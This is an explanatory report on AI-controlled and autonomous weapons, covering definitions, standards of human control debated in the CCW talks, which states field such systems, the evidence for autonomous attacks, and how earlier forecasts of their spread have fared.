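# The spread of AI-controlled weapons among states and what it means for human control

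## What an AI-controlled weapon is and what human control means

An autonomous weapon system, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets using sensor data, without a person approving each attack. An AI-controlled weapon is an autonomous weapon that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to select targets; simpler autonomous weapons follow fixed rules. Much of the underlying technology is old. Automated target recognition, software that identifies objects such as vehicles in sensor data, has existed since the 1970s (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*).

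Governments have discussed these weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. In the meantime, international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, still applies. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. States dispute how much a person must know and decide, and when, for a machine's attack to meet those duties.

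### The steps of an attack

In an attack on vehicles on a road, a sensor detects moving objects, and somebody identifies whether they are tanks or buses. Somebody selects one as the target, and a person with the authority approves the strike. After a weapon hits the target, somebody assesses the damage and decides whether to attack again.

Software can take over detection, identification, selection, weapon guidance and much of the assessment, though not equally well. Detection is routine for any radar. Identification is harder, and Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that target recognition got rapidly worse in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. Developers now use machine learning for identification, in which the software derives patterns from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists soldiers, tanks and aircraft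 among the things such models can recognise in live sensor feeds.

Approval differs from the other steps because software removes the need to approve each attack rather than taking over the approval. A person approves a whole class of attacks when the weapon is activated, and the weapon then carries out whichever of them its sensor data triggers. The Turkish outlet Anews points out in an explainer that this person may not know exactly which target the weapon will hit, or when and where.

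The gap between approval and strike matters because the facts can change during it. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a special role in upholding the law of armed conflict, describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. Unlike a tank, the bus may be a military objective for only an hour, and a person who approved the attack that morning has no means of noticing when the hour is over.

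### Four cases

A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon system, because a person selects the target and fires. This is true even when software, some of which may be AI, keeps the aircraft level or holds the camera on a moving truck.

An air-defence gun in automatic mode is an AI-controlled weapon. The Phalanx, a radar-directed gun on warships, detects an incoming object, checks its movement against preset criteria and fires by itself. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen found that most weapons able to find and engage targets autonomously were defensive. Crews supervise these weapons, which can work on fixed rules and are meant to fire by themselves only where people would have too little time to respond.

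A loitering munition, which circles over an area before it dives into a target, can be an ordinary guided weapon or an autonomous weapon system. With terminal guidance, onboard software steers the last stretch of the flight without a radio link, which helps when the link is jammed. If the operator has marked one particular truck on a screen and the software only keeps the munition on that truck, a person has selected and approved the target, and the munition is an ordinary guided weapon. If the operator instead sends it to an area to hit any truck that matches a stored profile, the munition selects the target and is an autonomous weapon system. The airframe and camera can be identical in both cases. Loitering weapons were the only offensive type that Boulanin and Verbruggen knew could select their own targets, with people setting the area, the loitering time and the category of target beforehand.

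A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions to a person, who formally makes the decision. Wood and colleagues trace such systems to the 1970s, when they used complex decision trees. Recent ones use machine learning. MetaConstellation, made by the US company Palantir, combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media, and its models detect and track vehicles and structures in the images. A system like this can contain far more AI than an air-defence gun and still not be an autonomous weapon, because a person approves each strike. But that approval may be a weak safeguard because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough.

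| Case | Who or what picks the individual target | Autonomous weapon system? | Uses AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | The crew | No | Possibly, for flying or image analysis |
| Air-defence gun in automatic mode | The gun's software | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Loitering munition that follows a marked target | The operator | No | Often, to keep track of the target |
| Loitering munition that searches for a type of target | The munition's software | Yes | Often, though homing on radar signals can work by fixed rules |
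| Decision-support system | A person, from the software's proposals | No | Increasingly |

So whether a weapon is autonomous depends on who or what makes the decision, and whether it uses AI depends on its computing technique. Definitions of AI differ, however. Wood and colleagues define it as learning from data and improving its own behaviour, which a gun with preset criteria does not do. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), use the term for any technique that lets computers solve complex problems that once required human cognition. Under that definition, a gun that tracks and shoots down missiles might well count as AI. A list of states with "AI weapons" can therefore grow or shrink depending on the definition used.

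### What the definition counts

The definition of an autonomous weapon system has been disputed for a similar reason, since it determines which weapons any future rules would cover. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) has led the CCW talks since 2017 and worked from a draft that it kept revising. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), in its December 2025 version, defines such a system as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. Delegates argued longest over the words "lethal" and "identify".

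Bruun and colleagues report that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping "lethal" in the definition because the word is in the group's mandate and title. Most states wanted to drop it. They argued that lethality results from how a weapon is used and is not a property of the weapon itself, and that the word could open a loophole for systems that injure people or damage objects. For example, whether a munition built to destroy radar stations kills anyone depends on whether the crew is at the station. The ICRC suggested resolving the dispute by keeping the word and adding that a system stays within the definition even if its use causes no deaths, which would mean that "lethal" excludes very little.

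The dispute over "identify" is harder. India, Japan and Singapore wanted a weapon to count only if it identifies, selects and engages targets, since a definition without identification might include ordinary guided missiles. Most other states, among them New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, replied that selecting already includes identifying and that the extra word could narrow the category too far. For example, a government could argue that a device that fires at any warm moving object selects and engages targets but doesn't identify them, which would exempt one of the least discriminating kinds of weapon from the rules. SIPRI's *Towards Multilateral Policy on AWS* (2025) omits the word and defines the weapons by their ability to select targets and apply force to them. The chair put "identify" back into the December draft. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14,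 No. 1* explains that, to address the objection, he added a clause saying that a system still counts if an operator has set the parameters of its targets.

The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026. The report is not binding, and in November the CCW states gave the group until 2028 to recommend a legal form. Hours before the adoption, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, stated for the record how the group understood its definition, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. He said the definition depends on what a system is capable of doing, and that the group had considered but not adopted wording based on a system's purpose or primary function. He also distinguished a specific group of targets that the attackers themselves have determined, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the system chooses. A weapon that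 chooses within a class falls under the definition. This seems to imply that a munition sent against a formation that officers have identified does not, even if software picks the vehicle.

Under the capability test, a navy whose guns have an automatic mode counts as having autonomous weapons even if its crews never switch that mode on. Use is harder to establish than possession because, as Anews notes, public information does not always show how far people took part in a given attack.

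### In, on and out of the loop

A person is in the loop if the weapon cannot attack until that person approves. The drone pilot is in the loop, and so, formally, is an officer who approves targets that a decision-support system has proposed. A person is on the loop if the weapon attacks by itself while the person watches and can stop it, as with the crew of the automatic gun. People are out of the loop if nobody can intervene in time, as with the operator of a munition that searches for its own target after losing its radio link.

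These terms describe a situation more than a machine, since jamming can move the same munition from one category to another. The middle category also gives people less control than it suggests. If a crew uses automatic mode because people cannot react in the seconds available, its supervisor can hardly veto a burst that has just begun. The supervisor can switch the gun off before the next burst, which may shorten a mistake but will rarely prevent the first mistaken burst.

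### Three standards of human control

A person can be in the loop without understanding anything about the attack. States and campaigners have proposed standards to define what that person must contribute to it.

Meaningful human control requires people to understand, direct and be able to limit a weapon's use well enough to be responsible for it. Before an attack, a commander has to know how the system behaves and what it is likely to do in that particular place. The *Statement on Box V* (2026) by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, treats users' functional understanding of a system as a key component of such control. The ICRC adds that the weapon must identify, select and engage targets predictably and reliably enough for control to be meaningful. During the attack, the commander must still be able to direct and limit the weapon, but it is unclear how closely. Bruun and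 colleagues think the position of the states that demand meaningful control implies constant, analytical decision-making by a person. If so, hardly any autonomous weapon could qualify, because these weapons are meant to work without constant human decisions. On a looser reading, tight limits on where and how long a weapon operates could replace some of the commander's attention.

Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense first issued in 2012, requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase uses "judgment" rather than "control", which matters in practice because a commander can finish judging before launch, by weighing the type of target, the area, the likely presence of civilians and the weapon's known performance. Read literally, the phrase does not require anyone to watch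 the weapon afterwards or to be able to recall it, unless the circumstances make that appropriate. Bruun and colleagues report that the United States argued in Geneva that judgment and control are useful guidance for obeying the law but are not themselves existing legal requirements.

The chair of the Geneva talks put "context-appropriate human control and judgment" into the draft as a compromise. It requires a human role that depends on the circumstances of use. The phrase alone would be little more specific than the American one, but the December 2025 text attached concrete measures. Before an attack, a human within a responsible chain of command should assess the legal obligations, and those responsible should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements so that they can anticipate and control the effects. During the attack, the system should not be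 able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, including through learning as it operates. It should also be possible to deactivate the weapon in time, or the weapon should carry a mechanism that destroys or disables it. Because either is enough, a munition with a timer and no radio link could satisfy this last measure without anyone monitoring it.

Suppose a commander releases a munition to search a sparsely populated valley for thirty minutes, with a stored target profile for self-propelled artillery and no radio link. The attack fails the strict reading of meaningful human control because no one decides anything during those thirty minutes. It can pass the American standard if the commander weighed the risks beforehand. It can probably pass the compromise standard too, because its area, time and targets are limited, but the same munition would be much harder to defend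 over a town or with no time limit.

Most states accepted the compromise term in 2025 without agreeing on its legal force. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC held that existing law already implies human control and judgment, and the United States denied it. The final report of September 2026 affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the adopted text no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and blames late demands by Russia, the United States and others for weakening it. A week later, In den Bosch presented the report at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* and said that it still requires people to be able to understand a system's use and anticipated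 effects. Both accounts can be true, in which case a commander has a duty to understand what the weapon will do, but the text no longer explicitly requires the weapon to be predictable enough to understand.

Governments also read the remaining words differently. Türkiye declared that they do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia accepts that human control is important for obeying the law but wants each state to choose its forms and methods, which comes close to letting each government judge its own compliance. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) treats the choice between "meaningful" and "context-appropriate" as secondary to the content. The drafting history supports this view, and a commander can learn more from the limits on area, time and targets than from either adjective.

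### More states, or more autonomy

Proliferation is the spread of a weapon to more states. Growth in the number or autonomy of the weapons that one state holds is a different process, and either can happen without the other. A small navy that buys an automatic gun of a decades-old design increases the number of states with the weapon but does not advance the technology. When a large army updates the software on munitions it already owns so that they pick out trucks themselves instead of following a marked one, the number of states stays the same, but the software now selects the target, which operators used to do for every strike. Outsiders are more likely to notice the navy's purchase, because it involves a contract and a delivery. The army's update may leave no public trace, even though it can turn an entire existing stockpile into autonomous weapons under the capability test.

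## Which states have, build or buy these weapons

Boulanin and Verbruggen reported that by 2017 at least 89 countries owned automatic air-defence systems, but only Israel had produced working loitering munitions that could find and attack targets by themselves. Both are autonomous weapons, so any count of the states that have them depends on the type of weapon and on whether a state must have built it, bought it, or let it attack without human approval.

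### States and their systems

Public information about these weapons is uneven, and much of it is old. Boulanin and Verbruggen described individual weapons and the role of their operators in detail, but some of those weapons may have left service since 2017 and others may have gained new functions. *State of AI* (Slijper, Beck and Kayser, 2019), a study for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, covers seven states. SIPRI (2026) covers the wars of 2025 in its yearbook summary but gives few details of individual weapons.

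| State | System | Status at the date of the source | Human role claimed in public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Phalanx naval gun | In use | Crew supervises and can stop it | Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017 |
| United States | ATLAS, targeting software for ground vehicles | In development | A person apparently makes the final decision to attack | Slijper and colleagues, 2019 |
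| China | Active protection systems for armoured vehicles | Developed or bought | Crew can override the system or shut it down | Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017 |
| Russia | S-400 air-defence system; Afghanit active protection system | S-400 in production; Afghanit expected on tanks in 2017 | Operators supervise the S-400; tank crews can override Afghanit | Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017 |
| Israel | Harpy loitering munition | In use and exported | None after launch | Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017 |
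| Israel | Harop loitering munition | In use and exported | In one mode an operator can abort until seconds before impact; in the other, none after launch | Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017 |
| Ukraine | Attack drones of Operation Spider's Web | Used in June 2025 | Not stated | SIPRI, 2026 |
| Türkiye | Loitering munitions | In development | Remote control, the norm for this type | Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017 |
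| South Korea | Super aEgis II sentry gun | In use and exported | Operator unlocks the gun and gives the order to fire, according to the maker | Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017 |
| India | Military systems with autonomous functions, type not specified | In use or in development | Not specified | Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017 |
| Iran | Loitering munitions | In development | Remote control, the norm for this type | Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017 |
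| United Kingdom | Dual-Mode Brimstone missile | In use | Operator sets the search area before launch and can choose to guide the missile by laser | Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017 |
| France | Active protection systems for armoured vehicles | Developed | Crew can override the system or shut it down | Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017 |
| Germany | Active Defense System for armoured vehicles; TARES loitering munition | The first fairly mature; the second cancelled | Crew can override the first | Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017 |
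| Norway | Joint Strike Missile | In development | Unclear | Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017 |
| Azerbaijan | Harop loitering munition | Bought; used in 2016 | Operator reportedly stayed in the loop | Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017 |
| Qatar and the United Arab Emirates | Super aEgis II sentry gun | Reportedly bought | As for South Korea | Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017 |

The evidence is strongest for Israel, South Korea and the United Kingdom, because Boulanin and Verbruggen describe how particular weapons from those countries operate. It is weakest for India, one of twelve countries whose systems they catalogued. That listing shows only that India had or was developing a military system with some autonomous function, possibly an unarmed one.

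Türkiye and Iran were developing small and medium-sized loitering munitions in 2017, a type that armies use to support ground troops. Operators flew most such munitions by remote control. Türkiye later took the position in Geneva that human control need not be constant. This would allow munitions that search on their own, but it does not prove that the Turkish army has them.

Ukraine is hard to place for a different reason. According to SIPRI, it smuggled more than 100 attack drones into Russia over several months and used them to attack several airbases on 1 June 2025, reportedly damaging 41 aircraft. The operation shows that Ukraine can use armed drones in large numbers and far from home, but not whether a pilot steered each drone onto its target or software did some of the steering. Jamming gives Ukraine a reason to use onboard guidance, but that alone would not make its drones autonomous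 weapons.

In the United States, developers were adding autonomy to equipment the armed forces already owned. Slijper and colleagues describe CODE, a programme in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would write software for existing drones. The software would let a group of drones find and engage targets in contested airspace, under set rules and with minimal supervision. The US Army wanted ATLAS to let ground vehicles acquire, identify and engage targets at least three times faster than crews could by hand.

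A senior American official's assurance about human control can be sincere without binding anyone who designs or fires a weapon. In 2016 Bob Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, said that there would always be "a man in the loop" for decisions over life and death. A Pentagon spokesperson later recommended against saying that the department required a "human in the loop", because Directive 3000.09 does not use that phrase.

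### What the claimed human role amounts to

Terms such as "supervision" and "override" can describe very different degrees of human control, depending on how fast the weapon works and when a person can intervene.

An active protection system defends an armoured vehicle against rockets and missiles. Its sensor detects an incoming object, software evaluates the object's speed and path, and the system fires at it. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite a calculation that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy launches it from at least 400 metres away. A system that reacts in half a millisecond can stop one launched from within ten metres. Nobody can approve a shot in that time, and all 17 models that Boulanin and Verbruggen found were designed to carry out the whole sequence without human input. As with an automatic naval gun, the crew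 can do little more to override the system than switch it off.

The Super aEgis II is a gun turret for guarding borders and bases. Its maker, the South Korean company DODAAM, originally designed it to do everything itself, including questioning and warning the people it detected. Prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes, and DODAAM then revised it to offer three modes. In the first, an operator must approve each shot. In the second, the operator can only intervene, and in the third, the operator does not watch. The company says all its customers use the first mode, in which the operator types a password to unlock the gun and then orders it to fire.

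This safeguard matters because the gun can detect a person three kilometres away in daylight but cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. The safeguard is a setting that the owner can change, so Qatar and the United Arab Emirates would own an autonomous weapon under the capability test from the Geneva talks.

With the British Brimstone missile, the important human decisions come before launch. An operator judges whether friendly forces or civilians might be in an area, then assigns the missile that area and a type of target. The missile searches the area by radar for armoured vehicles and reportedly rejects buses, cars and buildings. Several missiles fired together can coordinate so that they do not all hit the same vehicle. The operator can guide the missile by laser, but it has no mode that makes it wait for approval.

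Boulanin and Verbruggen called Brimstone the only guided munition then in service that could select its own targets. This makes it an exception to their general finding that loitering munitions were the only offensive weapons with this ability. A survey limited to drones can therefore miss an autonomous weapon in an ordinary missile inventory.

The Israeli Harpy works in a similar way but finds its targets by their radar signals. It flies to a set area, searches for air-defence radars and dives at one, with no further human input. The Harop, an upgrade, can do the same, but it also has cameras and a data link, so an operator can watch it approach a target such as an armoured vehicle and call off the attack. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, users seem to reserve the fully autonomous mode for attacks on air defences. Radar stations are easier to recognise than most targets because they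 transmit signals.

Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States each began developing loitering munitions that could attack on their own, then cancelled them before development was complete. Cost and technical problems contributed, but Boulanin and Verbruggen considered the controversy over autonomous targeting a key reason. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon that it could not control at all times. All three countries had the technical base to continue, so by 2017 some states that could build these weapons did not own them.

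### How two earlier surveys counted

Boulanin and Verbruggen built the larger of the two older surveys. They searched open sources and, by April 2017, had found 381 military systems with autonomous functions that twelve countries had deployed or were developing. The twelve were China, Sweden and the ten countries they ranked as the largest arms producers outside China. The twelve did not include Ukraine, Türkiye or Iran.

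Only 175 of the 381 systems were armed, while 195 were unarmed and the researchers could not classify the other 11. Developers were still working on 131 of the systems and had cancelled another 11. Movement was the most common autonomous function, and 277 systems could move on their own, for example to follow a route or land.

Autonomy supported some part of targeting in 154 systems. These divide as follows:

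| What the software does | Systems |
|---|---|
| Helps a person who decides whether to attack | 50 |
| Helps a person, but may also be able to attack alone; open sources do not settle it | 31 |
| Can attack without an operator's direct involvement | 49 |
| Finds targets for others, mostly from an unarmed system | 24 |

About 13 per cent of the systems in the dataset, 49 in all, could certainly attack without an operator. If all the unclear cases could too, the share would be 21 per cent. Most of the 49 were defences against incoming projectiles. The unclear cases were mainly air-defence systems, which armies have used for decades and manufacturers describe fairly openly. If researchers could not establish whether those systems fire by themselves, they are unlikely to do better with a new drone whose software changes from month to month.

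The inclusion rules also affected the result. The dataset leaves out guided munitions, including Brimstone, mainly because cataloguing them would have been a study in itself. It includes loitering munitions only if they can stay in the air for more than 30 minutes, which excludes the small American Switchblade, which can loiter for ten. It also counts models, so a gun that thirty navies own appears once. Boulanin and Verbruggen intended the dataset to show what kinds of autonomy existed, and it does this well, but it cannot show how many autonomous weapons the world had or how fast they were spreading.

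In 2019, Slijper and colleagues studied seven states that were among the most heavily involved in military AI: the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and South Korea. They used public information to describe each state's policy, military projects, and cooperation with companies and universities. They chose the seven states at the start, so the study doesn't show how many states have autonomous weapons.

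Researchers who studied seven states found that all seven had made AI part of their military strategy and that weapons in all of them were becoming more autonomous. The most striking examples were two Israeli loitering munitions, the Harpy and the SkyStriker. Of the seven states, only the United States had an official policy specifically on autonomous weapons.

Because much technical information is secret, Slijper and colleagues drew no conclusions about how autonomous the weapons really were or how much control people had over them. Their evidence therefore shows that governments and manufacturers increasingly claimed or sought autonomy, but not that machines were making more of the decisions. PAX was also campaigning for a moratorium and wanted to dissuade companies from contributing to these weapons, which gave it a reason to emphasise warning signs. However, it found most of the programmes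 it listed in official announcements or the specialist press.

### How the definition changes the count

The widest category is military AI of any kind. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) includes surveillance, decision-making and easier administration among the effects of military AI. A map of military AI would therefore include an army that uses AI to sort its paperwork, and readers could infer very little about that army's weapons from its appearance on the map.

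Some trackers count policies rather than weapons. MacKenzie, in *ARI releases new map tool to track global AI defense policies*, presents a map by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that compares how 45 countries govern AI in defence, including their rules on buying, ethics, safety and working with allies. A government can publish such rules before it owns any AI-controlled weapons, or own them for years without publishing any rules. MacKenzie also reports a sharp rise in new policies over two years, which someone who saw only the map could easily mistake for a rise in weapons.

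The numbers change again when the subject is a particular kind of weapon:

| What one counts | Number of states | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks for governing military AI | 45 on one map | MacKenzie |
| Automatic air-defence systems in the arsenal | At least 89 | Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017 |
| Active protection systems, developed or acquired | 10 | Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017 |
| Sentry guns for use against people | 4, including 2 reported buyers | Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017 |
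| Work begun on a loitering munition that can attack alone | At least 4 | Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017 |
| Such a loitering munition completed and in service with its maker | 1 | Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017 |
| Active protection systems clearly reported in combat | 2 | Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017 |

In 2017, 89 states had automatic air defences, more than appear on a much later map of military AI policy. The number is higher because automatic air defence does not need AI in the modern sense. American engineers built the first such system during the Second World War, and the oldest model still in use in 2017, the Soviet S-75, dated from 1957. Poorer states could buy such systems long before anyone trained software to recognise a tank. The figure of 89 may also be somewhat too high, since the map that accompanies it includes semi-automatic systems, which need a person's approval at some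 point.

Whether the United States, the world's largest military power, had autonomous weapons in 2017 depends on the definition. It had had automatic air defence for decades and produced more types of these systems than any other country. It was also, with Israel, a leading maker of small loitering munitions, but operators flew those remotely, and the American projects for munitions that could attack on their own had been cancelled. The United States is among the ten states in the row for active protection systems because it had developed them, although it had not formally fielded one by 2017.

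Azerbaijan owns the Harop, a loitering munition. Because the Harop has an autonomous mode, Azerbaijan counts as a state with autonomous weapons under the capability test. It does not count as one if the criterion is an attack that no person approved, because its forces reportedly kept an operator in the loop when they used the Harop in 2016.

Counting buyers makes the difference between these criteria larger. Israel was the only maker in the narrowest row for loitering munitions, but many more states owned such weapons because Israel had exported the Harpy and similar models to numerous countries.

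### How widely autonomous attack is already practised

The clearest evidence of machines firing without approval comes from active protection systems, which defend vehicles by intercepting incoming rockets and missiles. These systems leave no time for approval, so no person individually approves the interceptions they make. Israel's army used one such system, Trophy, on its Merkava tanks in Gaza in 2014 and reported losing far fewer armoured vehicles than in its 2006 war in Lebanon. Boulanin and Verbruggen also found clear reports that Russia had used active protection systems in combat. Trophy reportedly caused no civilian casualties in 2014, but many active protection systems fire explosive charges that can injure people near the vehicle, which is one reason the United States was cautious about them.

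The evidence is much weaker for attacks on vehicles and people. In April 2016 Azerbaijan used the Harop against six Armenian targets in Nagorno-Karabakh, including artillery, air-defence systems and a bus full of volunteers. Reports that an operator remained in the loop are plausible for the bus, since the Harop's autonomous mode looks for radar signals. They are harder to assess for the air-defence systems, which that mode is designed to attack, and someone who saw the explosion could not have told whether an operator was involved.

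Sentry guns have also been deployed in conflict zones. Israel placed its Sentry Tech guns along the border with Gaza, and South Korea sent the SGR-A1, since retired, to Afghanistan and Iraq as an experiment. Both guns reportedly could only alert an operator, who then took control and decided whether to shoot. Their deployment shows that armies wanted machines to watch people, but it is not an example of autonomous attack.

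More recent accounts disagree about how common autonomous attacks have become. SIPRI lists autonomous weapon systems among the technologies that are now "routinely used" in armed conflicts, along with precision-strike weapons, AI-assisted targeting, drone swarms and cyber operations. But in an Associated Press report that the broadcaster WFTV carried in November 2026, activists said armies have deployed drones that can strike targets independently only in "some select instances" and have not rolled them out widely.

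Part of the disagreement comes from the definition. SIPRI's yearbook uses one that covers an air-defence gun in automatic mode. SIPRI also reports that attackers in 2025 fired large salvos of missiles and drones to overwhelm air defences. A crew facing such a salvo has good reason to let its system fire by itself, so routine use is easy to believe if interceptions count. The Associated Press report concerns armed drones, a much smaller group and the one that worries most campaigners.

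SIPRI's account of drones is closer to the activists' view than its sentence on routine use suggests. It describes states as shifting towards more autonomous drones and mentions a "push towards" fully autonomous lethal ones, which implies that such drones are not yet standard equipment. It links the reported uses of AI in Gaza and Ukraine to decision-support systems, where a person formally approves the target. The sentence on routine use names no weapon, place or number, so it is weak evidence that drones regularly choose their own targets on the ground.

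The activists' estimate is more specific, but the Associated Press report gives no details of the instances, so readers cannot check whether the drones selected their targets or only followed targets that operators had marked. Campaigners also have reasons to give either a high or a low estimate. A high one would make the danger seem more urgent, while a low one would support humanitarian groups' argument that governments should act before the weapons become too common to regulate easily.

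The evidence suggests that automatic interception is an established practice. It also suggests, with much less certainty, that drones have chosen and attacked their own targets in a small number of cases at most times and places where anyone has looked. A large army could be doing this often without outsiders knowing.

### Why outsiders can rarely verify autonomy

An autonomous attack usually looks like any other attack, since the same munition can often either select its own target or strike one chosen by an operator. Video of the impact can seldom show who or what selected the target, because that happened earlier, in software or on an operator's screen.

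The settings that would explain the attack are mostly secret. Boulanin and Verbruggen found too little information on the rules for using air-defence systems to compare them in detail. How active protection systems rank several incoming threats is classified, and the same is probably true of missiles such as Brimstone. Even if a manufacturer publishes a weapon's modes, an outsider needs to know which one the crew used that day.

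The word "autonomous" also causes confusion because it has two meanings. Missile engineers often use it for a weapon that can find its way to a target that a person has already assigned. In the debate on autonomous weapons, it means that the weapon selects the target. A brochure for an "autonomous" missile can therefore be accurate in the first sense, and a journalist or researcher who assumes the second may add a state to the list by mistake.

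The people who do know have their own interests. A manufacturer may advertise autonomy to attract buyers, then stress human control or precision to reassure them. The Norwegian company Kongsberg, for instance, says its Naval Strike Missile and Joint Strike Missile have a close to zero probability of attacking civilian ships by accident. DODAAM says all its customers require an operator to approve each shot. Both statements may be true, but neither comes from an independent source.

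Research programmes are also hard to follow. Slijper and colleagues found that civilian and military research in China had become increasingly difficult to separate, and that in most of the seven states new ideas in AI came mainly from private firms. Software that recognises vehicles in video can be used in a traffic camera or a munition, so an outsider who learns that a state has it can infer something about what the state could build but almost nothing about the weapons it has.

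An investigator who reaches the wreck of a munition may be able to identify the model and the maker. To establish whether a person approved the attack, the investigator would also need the munition's settings at launch and a record of its communications with its operator. Any such records belong to the attacking army, which has a strong legal interest in saying that a person was in control.

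## What was forecast about their spread, and how the forecasts have fared

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a weapon chose its own target, so they struggle to check predictions about how far such weapons would spread. The best-known predictions, which researchers and company founders published between 2015 and 2019, are even harder to check because they give no number of states and hardly ever give a date.

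Some of these predictions are extrapolated from announced programmes, on the assumption that governments will get the weapons they say they are funding. Others are based on the argument that states will want the weapons because they are cheap, fast or useful, whatever governments have announced so far. Numerical forecasts, such as twenty states by 2030, give a quantity and a date and are the easiest to prove wrong.

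### What people predicted between 2015 and 2019

AI and robotics researchers announced the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) at a conference on 28 July. The institute, a think tank that works on the risks of powerful technologies, has since collected more than 34,000 signatures for it. The signatories thought autonomous weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades". They wrote that if any major military power pushed ahead, a global arms race was virtually inevitable, and the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They reasoned that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no expensive or scarce raw materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them, and terrorists, dictators and warlords would eventually get them too.

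This argument rests on incentives and costs, and it has almost no deadlines. "Years, not decades" could mean three years or nineteen, and a weapon can be feasible long before anyone builds it. The letter defines autonomous weapons more clearly, giving the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet preset criteria and kills them. It excludes cruise missiles and drones for which people make all the targeting decisions.

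IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons* reprints a second letter, which 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries addressed to the United Nations in August 2017. *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban on Killer Robots* (Conn, 2017) lists Elon Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman among the signatories. The founders warned that autonomous weapons would allow wars on a larger scale than ever, and faster than people can comprehend. They said there was not long to act, but gave no timeframe.

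One of the organisers, the AI researcher Toby Walsh, told IEEE Spectrum that in the short term he worried more about "stupid AI than smart AI", meaning machines that make life-and-death decisions but cannot comply with the law of war. He expected an arms race only in the longer term. Ryan Gariepy, the first person to sign, said he knew of no feature that an outsider could easily audit to tell a fully autonomous weapon from a semi-autonomous one. He was discussing how to enforce a ban, but anyone counting the states with such weapons has the same problem.

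*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, February 2018) described what attackers might do with AI that already existed or was plausible within five years. Its scenarios included a cleaning robot that carries a bomb into a ministry and one person who launches many armed drones at once. It stated that these were not definitive forecasts and that some might never happen. It also excluded competition between states and conflicts that escalate out of control because of ever-faster autonomous weapons, so it contains little about which governments would acquire such weapons.

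Brundage and colleagues gave a reason to expect fast spread when they pointed out that other developers often reproduce new AI algorithms within days or weeks, whereas drones and powerful computers cost money. They also predicted that a strong international ban was unlikely in the near term because key states opposed it, although governments might develop weaker norms.

The study of seven states by Slijper and colleagues most clearly extrapolates from announced programmes. In 2017 Kalashnikov, the Russian gun maker, announced an automated combat module that it said could identify targets and make decisions. DARPA wanted swarms of 250 or more uncrewed vehicles for urban operations. When the Future of Life Institute presented the study in May 2019, it wrote that such investments appeared to mark the early stages of an AI arms race.

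Claims based on announced programmes are easier to check than arguments from incentives, because anyone can look up later whether a programme produced a weapon. But governments cancel programmes, as Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States did with their early autonomous loitering munitions. The method also misses states outside its sample of seven, such as Türkiye, which has since become the leading exporter of armed drones.

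Jayshree Pandya, chief executive of the firm Risk Group, also wrote about autonomous weapons in 2019. According to a short summary by the website OODA Loop, on which this account relies, she argued that the rapid spread of AI has started an arms race that makes AI-based weapons seem inevitable, and that the rush could lead to "algorithmic warfare" with potentially catastrophic consequences. She wanted people to ask whether they should develop such weapons, not only whether they could. In the summary, she argues from competitive pressure and gives no list of countries, date or probability, so her argument as reported cannot be scored.

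In *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (July 2019), Scharre made the broader prediction that military use of AI would probably become as widespread as military use of computers or electricity. He reasoned that governments could not realistically keep AI from one another because it is a general-purpose technology that commercial firms develop and researchers publish openly. At least two dozen countries had already released national AI plans.

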